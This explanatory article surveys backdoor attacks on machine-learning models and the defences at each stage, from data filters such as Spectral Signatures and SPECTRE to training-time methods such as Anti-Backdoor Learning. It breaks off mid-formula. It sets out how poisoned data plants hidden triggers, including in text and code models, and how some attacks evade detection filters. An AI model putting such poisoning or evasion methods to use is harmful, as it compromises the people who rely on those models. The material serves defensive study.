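# Stealthy backdoors in machine-learning models: the defences at each stage, and the evidence that attacks evade them

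## What is a backdoor, and what would make one stealthy?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. The trigger might be a yellow sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern over a photograph or an odd phrase in a piece of text. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour it causes.

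*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test defences, dates the first backdoor attacks to 2017 and covers 183 defence papers published since 2018. Attacks have multiplied too. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, describes an arms race in which each new method is soon followed by one that breaks its assumptions. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, so the basic ideas are easiest to see there.

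### How a classifier picks up a backdoor

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed list of classes; its answer is the class with the highest score. Between pixels and scores sit millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from a collection of images with their correct labels and a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from those labels. The training algorithm then looks for weights θ that make the average loss over all n examples small:

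$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here each x is an image, y is its label, f_θ(x) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss. After training, the owner checks how many images outside the training set the model labels correctly.

Under that formula, a model can lower its loss by learning any feature that helps predict the labels, whether or not the feature is a good reason for the label. Suppose a few hundred pictures of trucks, frogs and ships carry a small white square in one corner and the label "bird". The square is the only thing in those pictures that suggests "bird", so the model can lower its loss by learning that the square means "bird", in addition to what it learns about real birds. Ordinary pictures have no square, so the extra rule barely changes the loss on them.

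In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tried this on handwritten digits. Their ordinary network read 99.5% of the digits correctly. They retrained it with extra copies of some training images, each with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. They repeated the experiment for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The error rate on normal digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

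They then moved to American traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb, a picture of a flower. Each of the three backdoored networks took more than 90% of the triggered stop signs for speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs ran from 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honest network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

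A patch in the corner is easy to see. In the same year Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole picture instead, an attack now known as Blended. Each pixel of the altered image is a weighted average of the trigger pattern k and the original image x:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

A small α makes the pattern faint. The attack targeted a face-recognition system with about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, and the attacker knew neither the model nor the training data. Adding 115 photographs, with a pattern of random noise mixed in at 20%, was enough to plant the backdoor. The backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model.

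The backdoor's success depended on how strongly the attacker showed the noise pattern after training. With the noise at 20%, the same strength as in the training data, the system identified 53.74% of triggered faces as the target person. At 50%, it identified 97.43% as the target. The often-quoted success rate of over 97% therefore applies to an attacker who hides a faint trigger in the training data and presents a much stronger one to the camera.

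### Counting success: an example with 500 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify any image containing the trigger as "bird", the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters, so a rate of 1% means 500 images. The attacker picks 500 training images from the other classes, adds the trigger to each and changes its label to "bird".

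CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the 500 poisoned images labelled "bird" bring that class to 5,500, and one in eleven is poisoned. A defender who inspects the data class by class therefore finds a far higher proportion of poisoned images in this class than the overall rate of 1%.

Two numbers describe the attack once the model is trained. Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model gets right, so 9,430 out of 10,000 gives 94.30%. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. Researchers measure it by adding the trigger to the 9,000 test images that are not birds and counting how many the model calls birds, so 8,999 gives an ASR of 99.99%. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports both percentages for the BadNets attack at a 1% poisoning rate with no defence.

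*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) used even fewer images, poisoning 150 of them, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10. The clean model's accuracy was 94.7%. The BadNets model had the same accuracy and an attack success rate of 100%, while the Blended model scored 94.8% on both measures. An owner who checked only accuracy would not have detected either backdoor.

Leaving the real birds out of the ASR matters more than it may seem. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the exclusion into their definition, where T adds the trigger and t is the target class:

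$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\,[\,f_\theta(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\,]$$

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for ASR that doesn't exclude images already in the target class. If the target class is "bird", a clean CIFAR-10 model that recognises 94% of the birds has an ASR of at least 9.4% under this formula, because a tenth of the test images are birds. This hardly affects a claim of 99%, but it matters when someone reports that a repair has reduced the ASR to 10%, because under this formula the repair might have been completely successful.

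### What the attacker controls

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker can change only some of the training data, and the victim trains the model. Chen and colleagues study an attacker who can only add pictures to that data, and they point out that a single insider on a data-collection team could carry out such an attack.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker trains or edits the model and then hands it over. BadNets was originally an attack of this kind. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who sends a network design to an outside company for training and checks the accuracy of the model that comes back. The attackers poisoned the training data, but they also used their control of the training, and in some cases had to change settings such as the step size to make it converge. Later researchers used the same poisoning method without controlling the training, which is why Wu and colleagues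 list BadNets among the data-poisoning attacks.

A supply-chain attacker with full control can also add a term to the loss function that trains the model to represent triggered and ordinary images similarly. The attacker may not need data at all. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DFBA that alters a single neuron in each layer but the last of a finished model, with no retraining. A defender then has no poisoned examples to find.

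An attacker could have spread a backdoored model through a public download site. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of trained image networks, and found 22 entries without a checksum (a short code that lets a user confirm that a file is the one its maker published). One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. They also showed that a backdoor can survive some retraining. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored network for American traffic signs on clean images of Swedish ones. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained in the same way, dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

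Data-poisoning attacks also differ in whether the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. The fake birds in the CIFAR-10 example have false labels, which makes it a dirty-label attack. False labels are a weakness because they can expose the attack. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in this way, then trained a classifier on 1,024 examples known to be clean and used it to find the images whose labels fitted worst. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, which anyone could see were mislabelled. About one in 15 of those 300 images was therefore poisoned, compared with one in 500 in the full training set.

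A clean-label attack leaves the labels of the altered examples correct. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls this a realistic threat model when someone other than the attacker does the labelling. Its example is malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared database but anti-virus software labels them.

Backdoors are harder to plant when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. If a picture labelled "bird" does show a bird, the model can learn the label from the bird and has little need for the trigger. When Turner and colleagues ran the BadNets attack with correct labels only, it mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the target class's images poisoned, the ASR passed 50% for just one class out of ten. They then distorted the pictures slightly, so that a person could still recognise what they showed but a model could not do so easily, and learning the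 trigger again helped the model predict the label.

### Where a defender can step in

Defenders can act at four stages, which differ in what the defender has access to. The table follows the stages in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), but omits a fifth, which deals with tampering on the device where a model runs.

| Stage | What the defender holds | What the defender tries to do | Can someone who downloads a model use it? |
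|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training defence | The training data | Find the poisoned examples and remove or correct them | No |
| In-training defence | The data and control of the training run | Train on suspect data without learning the backdoor | No |
| Post-training defence | The finished model and, usually, a few clean examples | Decide whether the model has a backdoor, or repair it | Yes, with access to the weights |
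| Inference-time screening | The inputs as they arrive, and usually the model's answers | Reject triggered inputs, or correct the answers to them | Yes |

The last column follows from the threat models. Someone who trains a model on a data set from the internet can use all four rows, but someone who downloads a finished model has neither the data nor the training run. *MM-BD* (2022), a method for inspecting finished models, assumes a defender in this second position, who uses the classifier but never sees the training set. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) adds a harder case, a customer who reaches a model only through an online service and cannot alter it. That customer can still filter the inputs. Such a filter typically sits between the user and the model, according to the account of the four stages in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025).

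A dishonest company hired to train a model can poison its copy of the customer's data, and the customer would find nothing by checking the original. Evading a data filter therefore doesn't make a supply-chain attack stealthier, since the victim never has the poisoned data to filter.

"A few clean examples" can be quite a lot. In the tests of Wu and colleagues, the defences that retrain a suspect model get clean images equal to 5% of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500. A hospital or a bank may have that many trustworthy examples of its own, and a hobbyist may not. (Most published defences belong to this third row, by the count of Abad and colleagues.)

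Some defences fit in more than one row. Many pre-training defences first train a throwaway model on the suspect data, because poisoned examples are easier to spot in a model's internal representations than in the raw images. These defences count as pre-training because they run before the final model is trained. *BackdoorBench* lists one such method, activation clustering, as a pre-training defence in its text and as a post-training defence in a table.

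Two of these names have different meanings in work on language models. There, pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and "post-training" usually means the later phases that turn the result into a helpful assistant. In backdoor research, a pre-training defence takes place before the final model's training, and a post-training defence starts when all training is over, including whatever a language-model company would call post-training. From here on, "pre-training" with a hyphen and "post-training" have these security meanings. "Pretraining" without a hyphen means only the first phase of a language model's training, and the later phases go by their own names, such as fine-tuning.

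### Three things "stealthy" can mean

Nearly every attack paper calls its backdoor stealthy, but the word is used for at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The oldest kind of stealth is that a person does not notice the trigger. The trigger appears both in the training data, where an inspector might come across it, and in the picture that the attacker presents later. In the Blended attack, it is faint in the training data but can be bold in the later picture. Xu and colleagues put Blended among the attacks that a human inspector can easily spot, while Wu and colleagues class its trigger as invisible. Both can be right, because visibility depends on the pattern. Chen and colleagues tested a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, and at a strength of 20% the cartoon showed like a watermark while the noise was hard to see. A faint trigger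 also does little to hide the attack if a picture of a truck is labelled "bird".

A second claim is that a test does not flag the data or the model, and the meaning of this claim depends on the test. Gu and colleagues called their networks stealthy because the networks passed ordinary accuracy checks, a standard by which even a bright yellow sticker counts as a stealthy trigger. Tests built to find backdoors are more demanding, and the changes that hide a trigger from the eye can make it easier for these tests to detect. WaNet, an attack that bends an image very slightly, escapes human inspection and some early methods of searching for triggers, but its triggered images form a separate group inside the model. Xu and colleagues note that such invisible attacks can stand out more there than BadNets or Blended, and they suspect that a trigger that changes few pixels must produce a stronger internal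 response to work. Tajalli and colleagues also insist on distinguishing between passing a test and leaving no measurable trace.

The last claim is that a repair does not remove the backdoor. A defender can repair a model without knowing whether anything is wrong with it, so a repair can remove a backdoor that no test has detected. A cautious company could repair every model it downloads. Of the 17 defences that Xu and colleagues ran against 12 attacks, nine were repairs, which prune suspicious neurons or retrain the weights. For the CIFAR-10 attack with 500 images, the retraining method in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.26%, while benign accuracy fell from 94.30% to 92.65%.

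A repaired model can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify triggered images. For example, it may stop labelling a truck with a white square as a bird and start labelling it as a ship. Wu and colleagues therefore also report how often a repaired model assigns triggered images their true class. They found that this recovery was harder on data sets with more classes, where more wrong labels are possible.

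## How do defenders look for poisoned examples before training?

Defenders can try to remove poisoned examples from internet data before training a model on it, but these examples are often hard to identify from the raw data alone. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried to separate clean from poisoned images of handwritten digits by their pixels, and grouped only 58.6% correctly. When they trained a network on the same data and sorted the images by the network's internal activity instead, they grouped 99.97% correctly.

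An image's representation is the list of numbers that one of a network's last layers produces for it, and can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In a backdoored network, the representations of a class's poisoned examples tend to lie apart from those of its clean ones, which is called latent separability. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this for six existing attacks and suggested two reasons for it. First, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so the network learns an unusually strong internal signal for it. Second, the rule that a white square means "bird" has almost nothing to do with real birds, so training doesn't push the network to represent the two kinds of "bird" alike.

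### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this tendency into a filter. The defender trains an ordinary network on the suspect data and then treats each class separately:

1. Collect the representations r₁, …, rₙ of all n examples with that label.
2. Subtract their mean r̄ from each one, so that the points are centred on zero.
3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction along which the centred points are most spread out.
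4. Score each example by the square of its position along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and removes one and a half times that many.

The score in step 4 is

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Afterwards the defender discards the network and trains a new one on the remaining data.

Suppose the class "bird" has ten images, and each representation has only two numbers. Eight images show real birds, two at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other two are trucks with a white square, both at (0, 5). The mean of all ten points is (0, 1). After centring, the squared horizontal positions add up to 8 and the squared vertical positions to 48, so v points straight up. The real birds score 0 or 4, and the trucks score 16. A defender who expects two poisoned images removes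 the three with the highest scores, which are both trucks and one bird.

The method works here because the trucks themselves cause most of the vertical spread. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the gap between the average clean point and the average poisoned point. Along the line between those two averages, the variance of the whole class is the ordinary variance within the groups plus ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². In the example this extra term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, and the ordinary variance is only 0.8. Tran and colleagues proved that the poisoned examples stand out along v if

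$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is below one half. There is then a threshold such that less than a share ε of the clean examples score above it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples score below it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ten-image example narrowly misses it, with 25 on the left and 30 on the right, and the filter works anyway.

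The condition is harder to meet when the attacker poisons fewer images. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 500 poisoned images, one in eleven images labelled "bird" is poisoned, and the gap has to be about 8 times σ. With 50 poisoned images, it has to be about 25 times σ.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with small triggers such as a single coloured pixel, adding poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. In the 16 runs of their main results, the attack success rate was between 74.2% and 99.9% before filtering. After filtering and retraining, it was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without the trigger. Even in the worst run, where the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, the rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

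The filter also discards clean data, because it removes examples from every class, whether or not that class contains poison. When Qi and colleagues ran it on a data set with no poisoned images, it removed 15% of the images. The accuracy of the retrained network fell only from 92.0% to 90.9%.

### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues use the same kind of representations but look for groups directly. Their method, activation clustering, compresses each representation to about ten numbers and runs k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, here two. They assume that the network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons, and that this difference splits the representations into two clusters.

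K-means returns two groups even when a class is entirely clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. A quick test is to compare their sizes. In the paper's experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a poisoned class usually split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. A slower but more reliable test is to train another network without the suspect group and check how it classifies that group. If the images in the group are labelled "speed limit" but the new network classifies most of them as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

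The method separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The trigger in the film reviews was the signature "travelerthehorse", added to the end of positive reviews mislabelled "negative". All these tests used a lot of poison, at least 10% of the target class. The paper concluded that an attacker who controls only the data had no obvious way around the method.

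Filters that look for poisoned examples in a model's representations can miss them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned representations don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones with correct labels and no visible trigger. The experimenters gave the filter the class to examine and let it flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones.

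Spectral Signatures can also fail when the two groups are perfectly distinct. If the ten-image example is stretched tenfold sideways, the real birds lie at −10 or 10 on the horizontal axis, which becomes the direction of greatest spread. The birds then score 100 and the trucks 0, so the defender removes three real birds.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this commonly happens in real networks. It corrects the problem by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples have the same spread in every direction. In the stretched example, whitening divides the horizontal positions by ten, and the trucks score highest again. Because the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate the centre and spread of the clean majority even though some of the points are corrupt. The guarantee behind this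 step assumes that the clean representations follow a normal distribution and that there are enough of them. CIFAR-10 has too few, with 5,000 images per class and 4,096 numbers in each representation, so SPECTRE first compresses the representations.

The table gives the attack success rates that Hayase and colleagues measured for a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, after filtering and retraining.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
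|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the attack stronger. Hayase and colleagues attribute this, at least for Spectral Signatures, to the filter removing clean images and leaving the poisoned ones.

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the original results for Spectral Signatures, which worked in every reported run with 250 poisoned images. Different triggers may explain part of the gap. Tran and colleagues also reported results for the layer where their filter had removed the most poisoned images on average, and a defender can't choose a layer that way without knowing which images are poisoned.

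### Filters that test what a model can learn

Two other filters use the fact that learning about clean examples helps little with poisoned ones, instead of using how the examples are arranged in a network's representations. Learning to recognise real birds doesn't teach a model to label a truck with a white square "bird", nor does learning the rule about the square make it better at recognising birds.

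*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) defines a test for whether one set of examples, T, is incompatible with another, S. The test trains one model on a random fraction of S, such as half, and another on the same fraction of S and T combined, then measures both models' error on all of S. If adding T doesn't reduce the error, T is incompatible with S. The paper also considers how well a model trained on a random fraction of a set predicts the whole set. It proves that if a data set consists of two parts, and any subset of one is incompatible with any subset of the other, the smallest of the subsets best predicted in this way lies entirely inside one part.

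Nobody can try every subset, so the practical algorithm approximates the search. It trains a model on a sample, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and repeats this with ever smaller sets until a consistent group remains. It removes that group and starts again on the remaining examples. A model trained on each group then votes on whether the other groups look clean, with larger groups getting more weight. The method assumes that clean examples are the majority and are compatible with one another.

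The defence brought attack success below 1% in 134 of 165 combinations of data set, trigger and classes. In a direct comparison on one common type of attack, it succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, while the best of three older defences succeeded in 5. It did worse as the amount of poison grew, succeeding in 50 of 55 cases when 5% of the source class was poisoned but only 36 of 55 at 20%. Spectral Signatures does worse when there is too little poison, because it needs enough poisoned examples to affect the overall spread.

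Many defences need a small set of examples known to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tries only to find such a set inside the suspect data. The set has to be very pure. In the paper's tests, one detector found 99.95% of the poisoned images when it had 100 clean examples, but only 3.11% when one of those 100 was poisoned.

People weren't good enough at choosing clean examples either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional data labellers and gave each one 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. When the attack had changed both the picture and the label, the labellers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. When it had changed only the picture, they missed more than 86%, which is close to guessing. Against one clean-label attack, an automatic method based on distance from a typical image of the class selected 100 images as clean, and all of them were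 poisoned.

META-SIFT divides the data into two parts such that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It assumes that most examples are clean and that the poison changes the data enough to cause a large loss in this test. It learns a weight for each example, rather than trying every division, and keeps the examples with the highest weights. The paper reports that, in tests on four data sets and twelve types of poisoning, the method chose only clean examples in a wide range of cases. This is much easier than removing all the poison, because the defences that use the chosen examples can work with less than 1% of the data.

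### Perplexity filtering for text

For text, a defender can use a language model that already exists. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of n words is

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

where p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities. A high value means that the model finds the text surprising. Perplexity filtering removes the training texts with the highest values, on the assumption that a trigger makes a text look unnatural.

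If each word of a four-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Inserting a nonsense word with a probability of 0.00001 raises the perplexity to 63, if the other probabilities stay the same. In a text of 100 such words, the same insertion raises it only from 10 to about 11, and many clean texts with unusual names or spelling mistakes will score higher.

ONION, a text defence that *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tried alongside Spectral Signatures and activation clustering, deletes each word in turn and flags the ones whose deletion lowers the text's perplexity most. This test catches a signature like "travelerthehorse" more easily than a trigger that reads like an ordinary sentence.

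### Why "pre-training" is a slippery label

Perplexity filtering can run before anyone trains a classifier on the suspect data, but the image filters require training on that data. Spectral Signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all begin with a network trained on the data, including the poisoned examples, and incompatibility clustering trains repeatedly on parts of it. Surveys understandably place Spectral Signatures at different stages, since it cleans a data set by examining a trained network, and the whole procedure can also be seen as an unusual way of training.

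Several older filters require an extra network, which must be trained before filtering can begin. Zeng and colleagues needed about 90 minutes on one graphics card to train this network on CIFAR-10, a small data set by current standards.

These filters can also fail when the attacker trains the network whose representations they examine. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) considered an attacker who penalises the network during training for representing triggered and clean images differently. Against an ordinary backdoor, Spectral Signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data, and the retrained model had an attack success rate of at most 1.5%. Against networks trained with this penalty, it left between 47% and 69% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was about 90% or higher. Activation clustering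 also failed, with attack success rates between 74% and 96%.

These results are a problem for a defender who filters data with a model from an untrusted supplier. They matter less to someone who trains the throwaway network from scratch, because that training does not include the attacker's penalty.

### Weakening latent separability with data alone

That left open whether an attacker who can only change data could also hide the poisoned examples from these filters. Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to do this, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. Adap-Blend uses a faint pattern over the whole image, as the Blended attack does, and Adap-Patch uses small patches. Both poison the data so that the network can't rely on the trigger alone, which weakens the separation between clean and poisoned representations.

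The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that four filters removed, averaged over three runs. Each attack used 150 falsely labelled images, except Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, which used correct labels. The SCAn filter tests statistically whether a class is a mixture of two groups.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
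| BadNets | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Label-consistent | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Blended | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After filtering and retraining, Adap-Patch still had an attack success rate of at least 93.1%, and Adap-Blend at least 62.0%. The most important change is in the last column, where SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from every earlier attack in the test but almost none from these two. Activation clustering and SCAn had already failed completely against Blended, an attack from 2017, so their zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence about the new attacks.

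Qi and colleagues also measured the limits of this evasion. With no filter, Adap-Blend worked on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% for Blended. Both new attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. The attacks also weakened the separation between poisoned and clean images without removing it. The two groups still differed when the researchers used their own knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, but a better filter may be possible.

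The four filters in the table all depend on latent separability, so these figures don't show how incompatibility clustering or META-SIFT would fare.

### Filters proposed since

Later work has partly moved to other assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a defender must make some assumptions, because the task of finding poisoned examples is otherwise ill-defined. Its filter assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and doesn't require the representations to form clusters. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a method that again trains a model on the suspect data. The method identifies the poisoned class, extracts the important part of the trigger and uses that to find the poisoned images.

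Spectral Signatures is also still in use, including for models that read program code. The original method uses only the top singular vector, but *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* also reports results for several others. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) looks for better settings for the filter on code. Without a defence, every attack configuration it tried reached a 100% success rate, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

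## Can training be run so that the backdoor is not learned?

A pre-training filter has to find nearly all the poisoned examples, because the few it misses can be enough to plant the backdoor. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) report in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that some attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. An in-training defence leaves the suspect data in place and changes how the model learns from it. About a third of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work this way.

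Many of these defences rely on the observation that a model learns a simple trigger faster than it learns the real task. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. Within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs.

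A white square is easier to learn as a trigger than a bird is to recognise, because the square looks the same every time, while birds come in many shapes and poses and some photographs of them are unclear. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this weakness, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works badly or needs more poisoned examples.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

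Training for a while and then deleting the images with the lowest loss works badly as a defence, because some poisoned images still have a high loss early on and many clean images have a low loss later. When Li and colleagues took the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of them were poisoned.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning or ABL, first widens the gap. For 20 epochs it replaces each example's loss ℓ with

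$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where γ is 0.5. With the usual loss function, a loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. Above that threshold, training proceeds as normal. Below it the sign flips, so training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images therefore hovers around 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images drops too fast for the threshold to hold it. With this change, all 500 of the lowest-loss images in the BadNets test were poisoned.

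ABL sets those 500 images aside as the isolated set and then trains normally on all the data for another 60 epochs, which restores the model's accuracy but also teaches it the backdoor. In the last 20 epochs it minimises a different loss:

$$L = \text{average loss on the other 49,500 images} - \text{average loss on the isolated 500}$$

The minus sign means that training now raises the loss on the isolated images, which is called gradient ascent. If those images are trucks with a white square and the label "bird", the model learns not to label images that contain the square as "bird".

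At a poisoning rate of 10%, 4,500 poisoned images remain among the 49,500 that were not isolated. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 isolated images and trained a new model on the rest, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. ABL reduced it to 3.04%. All the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so breaking the link between the two on a few hundred images can break it for the others too.

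Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 0% to 29.81%. Average benign accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. That is still 4.36 percentage points below the 89.12% that the same network scored when trained on clean CIFAR-10, although Li and colleagues describe the two accuracies as almost the same.

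### Learning from pictures before labels

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) blames the usual practice of training a whole network on labels from the start, because this is what makes poisoned examples cluster together. The paper's method, DBD, trains in three stages:

1. Train every layer except the last ones without any labels, so that pictures that look alike get similar representations. A truck with a white square still looks mostly like a truck, so it ends up among the trucks.
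2. Freeze those layers and train the last ones on the labels. A "bird" in the middle of the trucks now looks like a labelling mistake, and its loss stays high.
3. Keep the labels of the low-loss examples, remove the labels of the others, and fine-tune the whole network on both groups.

ABL treats training examples with unusually low loss as suspect, while DBD does so for those with high loss. On CIFAR-10, DBD kept the attack success rate between 0.34% and 1.73% against BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, with benign accuracy between 91.20% and 92.41%.

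### Using one network to correct another

*Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor as a confounder, the statistical term for a hidden common cause. The attacker changes both the picture and its label, so the two become associated for a reason unrelated to what the picture shows. The defender could correct for this statistically if they knew which examples were poisoned, but they don't.

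Their method, CBD, trains a first network for only about five epochs, long enough to learn the trigger but not much else. It then trains a second network, with a penalty if its representations share information with those of the first. It also gives each example the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2}$$

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the losses of the first and second networks. Suppose the first network has a loss of 0.01 on a truck with a white square, and the second has a loss of 1. The truck's weight is then about 0.01, so the second network learns almost nothing from it. A clean bird on which both networks have a loss of 1 gets a weight of 0.5.

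Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, CBD reduced the average attack success rate from 99.65% to 1.60% and raised benign accuracy from 85.14% to 87.00%. Training took 10% to 20% longer. Zhang and colleagues put the overhead of DBD's label-free stage at around four times.

### Planting a second backdoor

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) let the model learn the attacker's backdoor but also train it to learn a stronger one of their own. Their method, PDB, needs a set of clean images 10% the size of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The defender adds a patch to each clean image and changes its label to the next class, so a ship (class 8) is labelled 9. The model then trains on these images together with the suspect data.

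Once the model is in use, the defender adds the same patch to every input and shifts every predicted class number back by one. If an attacker submits an image of a ship with a white square, the defender's patch should override the square, so that the model outputs 9 and the defender reads this as 8, the class for ships. The attacker can't copy the patch, because its pixels have a value of 2 and those of an ordinary image lie between 0 and 1.

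In tests with seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, PDB reduced the average attack success rate from 95.03% to 0.71%, and benign accuracy fell from 92.89% to 91.36%. But the attacker's backdoor remains in the model and works on any input without the patch. PDB therefore suits a company that runs its own model as a service, but it would do little for someone who downloaded the weights and didn't know about the patch.

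### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, interfere with training in order to find the poison. Their method, confusion training or CT, needs between 250 and 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10. It begins with a network trained on the suspect data and continues training it on two batches at a time, one of suspect images and one of clean images with random wrong labels. The loss at each step is

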